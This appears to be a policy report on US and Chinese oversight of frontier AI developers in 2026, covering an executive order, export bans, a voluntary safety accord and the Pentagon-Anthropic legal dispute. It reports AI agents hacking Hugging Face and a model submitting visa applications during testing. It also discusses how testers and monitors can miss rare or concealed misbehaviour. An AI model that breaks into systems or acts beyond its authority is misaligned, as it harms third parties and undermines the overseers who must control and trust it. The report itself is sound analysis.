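Belfield expects these institutions to take "years or decades" to build, but frontier developers release new models every few months. One company or country could build the system that negotiators meant to share while they were still arguing about votes. Even the pilot would have to wait for a new generation of chips.

Both proposals address this by starting small. The first steps in Belfield's plan, such as reporting rules and shared tests, are useful even if no joint project follows. Forethought proposes that the allies form a coalition before they approach Washington and prepare a treaty in case a shock suddenly makes politicians want one. The treaty would be temporary, with a permanent settlement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

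A prepared text would save months of drafting, but it would not give the United States a reason to sign. Forethought lists inducements, such as shared costs and first claim on new chips, and threats, such as withholding chipmaking equipment or banning American AI products. It concedes that many of the threats look unlikely now, but thinks they would become more credible if governments believed that superintelligence was close. By then, the allies would have very little time to carry them out. An equity stake is much faster to arrange. The Intel deal came about two weeks after Trump publicly demanded that the company's chief executive resign, but it gave Washington no control over what Intel makes.

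## How the United States oversaw frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government took two frontier models off the market and delayed the public release of a third. It had no licensing law and no known stake in any of the developers, and its stated policy was that cooperation was voluntary. Companies readily comply when officials ask for something they already planned to do, so the June cases, in which officials asked for things the companies didn't want, are better evidence of how voluntary the system was.

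### Executive Order 14409

The policy grew out of Anthropic's April announcement that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump postponed an executive order on AI in May and signed it on 2 June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An unsigned draft had given the government 90 days to review a model, but the signed order cut this to 30, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

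Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several federal agencies 60 days to set up a testing process and a voluntary framework for developers. It imposes no new duties on companies. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can impose such duties only if the Constitution or an existing law gives the president that power.

The test is a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can attack computer systems. The agencies set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models exceed it, which the order calls "covered frontier models". Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training their models to pass it, and stops foreign spies from learning which attacks worry the NSA most. But it also means developers can't run the tests on their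 own models.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is likely to be covered. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and it can help officials choose those partners. The public might wait longer than the partners for the model. Because 30 days is a maximum, a framework that gave the testers only three days would also satisfy the order.

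The benchmark covers only hacking, so the scheme would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as giving models human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

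The order's section on frontier models ends with a provision that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what that section authorizes. The order also preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and it expressly gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. As a result, the Commerce Department kept its power over exports and developers could not sue to enforce the provision, both of which mattered within ten days.

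### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such controls more often stop companies from sending advanced chips or missile parts to rival countries. The most detailed criticism of the policy, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls this use of them unprecedented. It comes from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration.

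US export law often treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A rule of this kind can therefore apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco. An AI company usually knows a customer's email address and payment card but not their citizenship, and a business customer may have staff from a dozen countries. Anthropic's own researchers also come from many countries. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, which was probably the only quick way to be sure of complying.

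American users also lost access to the models. Ten days earlier, the executive order had directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models so they could defend their networks. A ban that a company can obey only by switching off its models works against that aim.

The department's authority over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control technology on national security grounds. Its regulations let it act quickly by notifying a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. In August 2022, for example, it sent Nvidia such a notice about the company's best AI chips.

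It is less clear that using a chatbot involves an export at all. Fable's users received its answers but not its weights. In 2009 the department advised that selling computing capacity over the internet was not in itself an export, because the customer got a service rather than a product. The government could reply that some of what a model writes, such as working attack code, is itself controlled technology. That argument would more easily support blocking those answers than blocking the whole model.

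A company that disagrees with an export control has few ways to challenge it. The 2018 Act exempts these decisions from most of the law that lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. Anthropic could still have argued that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the First Amendment, as the mathematician did in *Bernstein*, another export licence case. But a lawsuit would probably have been too slow to help.

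Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence for the ban. Anthropic itself had announced that Mythos was good at hacking, so nobody had to take the government's word for it, but a strong capability doesn't by itself justify a ban. Fable was the version meant for the public, and the case for a ban depends on how much more harm people could do with it, with Anthropic's safeguards in place, than they already could with other models. A ban on foreign nationals also makes more sense if the worry is foreign spies than if the model is dangerous in anyone's hands.

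The Center accepts that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the motive, because Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February. The restriction turned out to be temporary, but the executive order did not specify how long such a ban could last or what a company had to show to end it.

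### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, two weeks after the ban, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it first released the models to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

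OpenAI agreed to the delay five weeks before the 60-day deadline for the benchmark and the framework. GPT-5.6 therefore went through something like the executive order's review before that review was due to exist. The government's request also went beyond the order, which describes giving officials access to a model before trusted partners get it but does not mention officials deciding when the model should go from those partners to the public.

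The Center thinks OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible and fits the timing, but it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's blueprint, published the day Trump signed the order, had called for government tests before release, and a company that wants the government as a customer also has reason to cooperate. But the blueprint left the final decision to the developer, and Altman plainly would have decided differently. Without the ban on Anthropic's models, OpenAI might have agreed to a few days of testing and then launched on schedule.

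The delay was short, at twelve days. OpenAI lost some revenue and suffered some embarrassment, and the partners got time to repair their software with the new models before attackers could use those models. Few people would object to the result if every request were like this one, though they might still object to the method.

The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two pieces represent one critic's view. The question about foreign governments matters because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests American models before release, and a rule against sharing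 would deprive developers of one of the few experienced testing teams outside the United States.

The government has a good reason to keep part of the framework secret, because attackers would learn from a published threshold for hacking ability what the NSA considers dangerous. But it could publish the procedure, including who makes each decision and how long the review lasts, without the threshold. A small developer approaching the frontier needs this information to plan a launch. The secrecy also affects whether people have good reason to accept the government's authority, which is a separate question from whether the reviews work.

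### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The next agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, was public. Six companies signed it on 29 September at the White House lunch where Trump announced a voluntary accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later reports name SpaceX instead of xAI, its AI business. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, although the Center counts Microsoft among the companies developing frontier models.

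The commitment has four points. Each company will:

- adopt controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- give its oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking or entering systems they shouldn't;
- have independent outsiders assess its work;
- have an independent committee of its board review internal reports on the controls.

The second point looked timely because, according to Duball, The New York Times had just reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commitment lets each company decide whether "enough authority" includes the power to stop a test or a release. This matters because a safety team can't do much if an executive with a launch date can overrule it.

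Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing". He also compared it to a constitution, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Axios' *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House announced no way to enforce the agreement.

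Supporters of self-governance liked the Joint Commitment better. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other governance questions unanswered. It improves on the White House commitments of 2023 in one respect, because auditors can examine information that companies have not made public. Researchers could score the 2023 commitments only from what companies chose to disclose.

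A company's voluntary promise can also acquire some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a company that misleads them about its risks. An AI company that advertised independent audits and then never held them would risk both. Duball noted that when Trump listed agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

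Private lawsuits may put more pressure on developers than the commitment does. Plaintiffs in a California class action argue that OpenAI broke the state's computer-fraud law when its agents hacked Hugging Face, and that it is no defence that the agents acted by themselves. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such cases could take years, but if courts hold developers liable for what their agents do, the companies will have a financial reason to keep the promises they made on 29 September.

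### The SI Force

Trump had also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. The name, which officials shorten to SI Force, follows his instruction to federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, defence undersecretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor.

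*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an incident involving an Anthropic model soon prompted the task force's first "action". A State Department spokesman said the model had submitted visa applications during testing. The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. Michael is to build a system through which developers report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) adds that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

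At that meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and control of the models themselves (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). This is broader than the executive order's benchmark and suggests that the task force sees dangers beyond hacking.

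A president can create a task force without Congress, but it can't fine a company or issue binding rules unless a statute authorizes it. Its members keep the powers of their own offices, so Ferguson's FTC could investigate a deceptive claim and the intelligence agencies could share warnings. If a developer simply failed to report an incident, the task force's leaders could complain publicly, ask another agency to act, or remind the company of what happened in June. The warning to companies didn't name a penalty.

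On 3 December the White House published dates for the September promises. By 31 December, each of the six companies is to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have the board committee meet. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

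The deadlines are in an awkward order, because a company must hire an auditor a month before it must have the standard the auditor will check it against. The company also writes that standard, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had met all its own requirements even if they were weak. An audit would still catch a company that ignored its own rules, which is useful given how OpenAI reportedly treated its staff's warnings.

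Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors as well. The writer has an obvious interest in a well-regulated audit business, but the argument is sound. Without rules, a careful auditor will lose customers to a cheaper one who asks fewer questions. Financial auditing had this problem. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies and banned those auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients. By early December the SI Force had set no similar rules for AI.

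### De facto licensing

The Center argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The government set a secret standard, chose or approved the early users, and decided when the public could use GPT-5.6. The ban on Anthropic's models showed other developers what could happen to them. The Center says experts across the political spectrum have reached the same conclusion.

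In response, the administration mostly cites its stated policy. The executive order disclaims licensing, and White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". The September commitment is voluntary, and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. On this view, a government request that a company agrees to voluntarily is not licensing. But Huston was describing the order itself, and her answer doesn't explain why the Commerce Department then used compulsion against Anthropic.

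The Center calls the ban a stark contradiction of the order. It probably didn't contradict the order legally, because the order left the department's export powers unchanged, but it did send developers a contradictory signal. On 2 June they had read that the government did not intend to require permission. By the end of the month, two of the three leading developers had found that they couldn't keep a model on the market, or launch one as planned, over officials' objections.

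No general rule required American developers to get permission for a release in 2026, and a company with a model below the secret threshold could presumably have released it immediately. For OpenAI and Anthropic in June and July, though, the situation differed little in practice from one in which permission was required. If a developer released a top model against the government's wishes and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence for the administration's account, but neither company provided such evidence over the summer.

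The critics' label fits June and July fairly well, but official permission in 2026 came without the usual protections of a licence, such as a published standard, a deadline or a right of appeal. The three bills in Congress in December would supply at least some of these. The Center wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn the decision.

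Favouritism is easier without them. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable, and so is launching before a competitor. The Center imagines an administration quietly naming one political party's national committee as a trusted partner and leaving out the other party's. It offers no evidence that anything like this happened, and such evidence would be hard to find because the framework is unpublished.

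### What the reviewers could check

Even an ideal procedure works only if the testers can find what they are looking for. Trump described the difficulty in September: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

The NSA is well suited to testing models for hacking ability. It knows how attacks on real networks work, and it could test a model on software flaws it knows about but has never published, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. Success would therefore be convincing evidence that the model can hack, but failure would be weaker evidence that it can't, because someone may later get more out of the same model with better tools or more computing time.

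CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has more general experience with AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test major new models before and after release. In 2025 CAISI's testing found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements left out some frontier developers and did not make the tests public. The executive order gives NIST only a consulting role and doesn't mention CAISI.

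The government's various checks cover different dangers:

| Danger | Main federal check in 2026 | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| A model that can break into networks | NSA's classified benchmark | Works only if the developer takes part, or officials can press it to |
| A model that helps make biological weapons | CAISI's agreements with developers | Outside the executive order's benchmark |
| A model that escapes during a developer's own tests | Reports to the SI Force | Officials find out afterwards, if the developer tells them |
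| Poor protection of model weights | Advice and joint testing by defence, energy and intelligence agencies | No required standard or inspection |

The help with protecting weights comes from a separate presidential memorandum of 5 June, which requires those agencies to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technology. The review scheme could, however, make theft a little easier. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract attackers.

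Thirty days is probably enough to learn whether a model is a capable hacker. It is less likely to reveal rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous by itself in one task out of every 10,000, and the testers give it 5,000 tasks. The chance that they see nothing wrong is:

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 61%

If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will misbehave about 100 times daily. The testers can improve their chances of catching this by choosing tasks likely to trigger it, and with the developer's help they can run far more than 5,000 tasks. They also need people to read the results, since a clever break-in may look like ordinary work in the logs.

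There is little sign that the government had those people to spare. The executive order required agencies to fund its tasks from existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources they would have for building the benchmark, or which organization should do which technical job. The Treasury had not specifically requested money in the 2027 budget for the new software-flaw clearinghouse it was to run. The US Tech Force, a federal hiring programme that the order relied on for more cybersecurity staff, had hired only ten people in total by early June, about six months after its launch. Tech Force recruits don't all test AI models, so that figure is better evidence of slow government hiring than of the size of the NSA's or CAISI's teams.

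Better staffing would not have helped prevent the incidents that worried people most that year, because they happened during tests. OpenAI's agents hacked other companies, and Anthropic's model applied for visas. A review that begins up to 30 days before a developer gives a finished model to its partners comes too late. To prevent such incidents, officials would have to be inside the company while it trained and tested the model, or rely on the company's own safety team to stop the test.

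## Military integration and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military was working closely with frontier developers well before the government began reviewing their releases. Defence integration means ties, such as contracts, classified deployments and cleared staff, that let the state use a company's models without owning any of the company. These arrangements are usually secret, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon brought many of the details into court. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

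### Contracts, classified models and cleared staff

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic and similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Classified work requires clearances for both the company and its staff. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. When OpenAI announced its own classified deal in February 2026, it said its cleared engineers would help the government use the models. The Army has also recruited from technology companies. In June 2025 it commissioned four executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer.

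Cleared engineers may see what the military does with a model, but staff at the company's headquarters often can't. Anthropic monitors the commercial version of Claude and can sometimes intervene when it detects harmful use. Claude Gov records only a risk score for each request, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the requests. Once the model is running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic can't change it or shut it off. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before anyone uses it in operations.

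The Pentagon therefore has almost complete control over the copy of the model it is using but very little over the next model, because it has to wait for Anthropic to train a better one and Anthropic decides how to do that.

The National Security Agency's use of Mythos shows how valuable that next model can be. News reports said the NSA had begun deploying Mythos by April 2026. According to The Cairo Review, reports in early June said the agency was using it to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably to prepare for later attacks. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which in March had declared Anthropic's products a risk to national security.

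### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

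In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and defence undersecretary Emil Michael then exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

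Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

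Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, an hour and 13 minutes before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to defence. Amazon and Google, which provide much of Anthropic's computing power and own shares in it, are both military contractors. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban could have left Anthropic without enough computing power to run its business.

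The talks continued anyway. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract, but they never reached a deal.

### Who sets the limits on lawful use

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights. If each supplier could add its own restrictions, commanders would need to know the terms of every product they used. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that vendors create uncertainty about operations when they reserve control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon also said it had no plans for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without human involvement. WFMD quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that such surveillance is illegal and that the department doesn't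 want such weapons.

Michael's best evidence was a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but an officer responding to an incoming attack could reasonably find it absurd to have to call the company.

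Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. Its argument was partly about reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude wasn't yet dependable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. The developer knows more than its customer about how the model fails. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI allows things "existing law was not written to address". Agencies can already buy Americans' phone-location records from data brokers, often without a warrant. A model could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles, even though each purchase might still be legal.

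The word "lawful" therefore resolves less of the dispute than it seems to. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban such weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. However, Amodei's argument about surveillance is about what the law should be, and a company has no special authority to decide that. The reliability argument is stronger, but it supports a restriction only until tests show the model can do the job.

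Anthropic's restrictions were also weaker than the public argument suggested, because the company couldn't enforce them technically or see whether the Pentagon was obeying them.

### Two laws and two courts

The sanctions threatened far more than Anthropic's Pentagon contract. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic told the court that the full sanctions could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Even at $2 billion, the loss would be 20 times the contract's annual value:

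$2 billion ÷ $100 million = 20

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. On 9 March the company filed two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two supply-chain laws.

Congress passed the first law, now known as section 3252, after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military systems. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first consult other officials and find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the government doesn't have to call the company an adversary. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the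 federal appeals court in Washington.

Lin suspended the sanctions on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252, and that the section gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott the company. The Pentagon remained free to buy AI from other suppliers.

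The Pentagon's explanation had also changed during the case. Michael's four-page memo of 2 March warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to the deployed model, the government raised the possibility that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. This worry has some basis, because tests can miss behaviour that a developer has trained a model to conceal. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models. The government's only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, and the Pentagon's evidence for this relied heavily on the company's statements to the press.

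The Washington court, by contrast, refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, because it was reluctant to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

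Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Together they allow the Pentagon to bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on those systems, but not to stop contractors from using Claude for other work. Anthropic signed the September safety commitment at the White House four days after the Washington court ruled against it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). There was no public sign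 of a decision by early December.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The Act lets the president require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before other customers' orders. The president can also direct how companies distribute scarce materials and services, and can collect information from industry. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make AI developers report their safety tests and large computing clusters. Anyone who deliberately disobeys an order can be jailed for up to a year and fined up to $10,000.

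The Act is most likely to work if the Pentagon orders a model that Anthropic already sells. Even then, federal rules let a supplier turn down an order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and the Pentagon could reply that the rule covers only ordinary commercial terms such as price and payment.

If the Pentagon got the model but Anthropic had trained it to refuse to help select targets, the Pentagon would need a retrained version. A supplier may also reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could say that no such model exists. A demand for the weights, with the right to retrain them, would go further. The Act no longer includes a power to requisition property, so the demand would have to qualify as an order for a product or service, and Anthropic doesn't normally sell its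 weights.

The clearest limit on the power to impose orders is that it excludes employment contracts, so the president can require a company to deliver a model but can't require its engineers to stay and build it. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, imagines a company that takes twice as long as usual to produce a retrained model under government orders. A few senior researchers leave, and investors and customers start to worry about political interference. The government eventually has to rescue the company, and by then other developers have overtaken it.

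This is a thought experiment, and researchers from frontier labs may overestimate how hard they are to replace. The essay is more convincing when it argues that a model the Pentagon obtained by compulsion might fall behind the best commercial models within three months, so officials would soon need Anthropic's cooperation again.

### The steel seizure and the price of taking weights

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Five years earlier, Congress had rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes. A president who seized model weights without a new law would face a similar legal objection.

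The steel case gives companies less protection when the government merely stops buying from them. Anthropic relied on it to challenge Trump's order to the agencies. This was the one major claim that Lin rejected, because the company hadn't shown that the president clearly lacked the constitutional authority to give the order. The order still failed because it was retaliation, but a president who was more restrained on social media might leave much less evidence of retaliation.

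Congress could authorize a seizure, but the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment would then require the government to pay "just compensation", which usually means market value. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this clause, so secret model weights would probably qualify. Temporary control can also be expensive. After the government ran a company's coal mine during the Second World War, it had to cover the company's losses (*United States v. Pewee Coal*, 1951).

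Copying the weights might cost the government far less than buying the company, because Anthropic would keep its own copy and could still sell access to it. If the government kept its copy secret and used it only for defence, a court might decide that Anthropic had lost little more than the fees the Pentagon would have paid. Anthropic would argue that the value of a secret depends on controlling who has it. Courts have not settled how to value a copy of a frontier model. The clause requires compensation for taking the weights but doesn't forbid it. The government would still need engineers who knew how to train the next model.

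### Contracts as a middle way

Contracts gave both sides much of what they wanted for about two years. The Pentagon got a powerful model without buying a company, and Anthropic sold its product with two restrictions. The arrangement failed when the Pentagon wanted new terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Two ordinary businesses could have parted ways at that point, but the Pentagon could also threaten Anthropic's business with everyone else.

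The outcome only weakly supports the idea that defence integration amounts to state control. Anthropic kept its restrictions despite intense pressure, and agencies continued to seek access to Mythos. Anthropic was able to refuse partly because most of its revenue came from elsewhere and a court suspended the sanctions within a month. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts would probably have given in. The Cairo Review predicts that the state will demand assured access and the power to override developers if frontier models become central to military operations, which would make refusal harder even for a large company.

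Competition also weakens a developer's restrictions. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If one company refuses to help with mass surveillance and another agrees, the refusal mostly determines who gets the contract. Congress, rather than Amodei or Hegseth, could set the same limits for every supplier by defining the forms of surveillance and autonomous weapons it wants to forbid.

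## How China steers its AI developers

China's arrangement is a hybrid with an unusually strong state. Leading developers such as Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are private companies that do their own research and compete hard with one another. Beijing doesn't run them, but many state agencies supervise them. Anthropic refused the Pentagon, sued it and stayed in business, but a Chinese developer would have much less hope of doing the same.

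China's Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, commits the state to supporting private companies as well as public ones, but also puts work on the private economy under the leadership of the Communist Party. The law lets capable private firms lead major national research projects and requires fair compensation when the state takes property.

China's legislature approved the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan in March 2026. The plan (EUCLERA's translation, *15th Five-Year Plan 2026-2030*) gives companies the principal role in deciding what research to do. Leading companies that take on national research tasks are to have "greater autonomy in technology pathway determination". The chapter on computing and models mentions "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" in half a sentence, but it doesn't set up a national project to build AGI.

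### Registration and security reviews

China's 2023 rules require a company to pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The supporting technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

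Chinese regulators review models before release and can block them, a power that US law doesn't provide. But the review mainly tests a model's answers to the public, including on politics, so a model that is very good at breaking into networks could pass. The classified American benchmark tests only hacking. China's 2023 rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally.

Registration is routine for most companies. According to a summary on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, not a strong source, the registry held 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms in April 2025, and rejected applicants often get little explanation. Officials are also stricter at some times than at others. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a "Catch-Up Era" from 2022 to early 2025, when the government loosened restrictions to help the economy.

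The internet regulator can also investigate a developer after it releases a model. In September 2026 the regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

### Money, chips and Party branches

State investors supplied 2 percent of the roughly 51 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in its first outside funding round, in June 2026. In the second round, in October, they supplied 27 percent of 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion), according to figures from The Information cited in 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The state investors included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life.

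That looks like a state buying its way in, but the money bought very little formal control. The second-round investors together hold 17.265 percent of DeepSeek through a partnership and have no votes, as reported by 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the partnership. If every investor paid the same price, the state's share from that round is:

27% × 17.265% = 4.7% of the company

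This is slightly less than the 5 percent that OpenAI reportedly offered Washington. The national AI fund is the one exception to the voting arrangement, because it invested outside Liang's partnership. It put about 1 billion yuan into the first round, which bought roughly 0.3 percent at the reported valuation of about 330 billion yuan.

A small stake can give the state influence over a company if it comes with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed fund with ties to the internet regulator took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of the three seats on its board.

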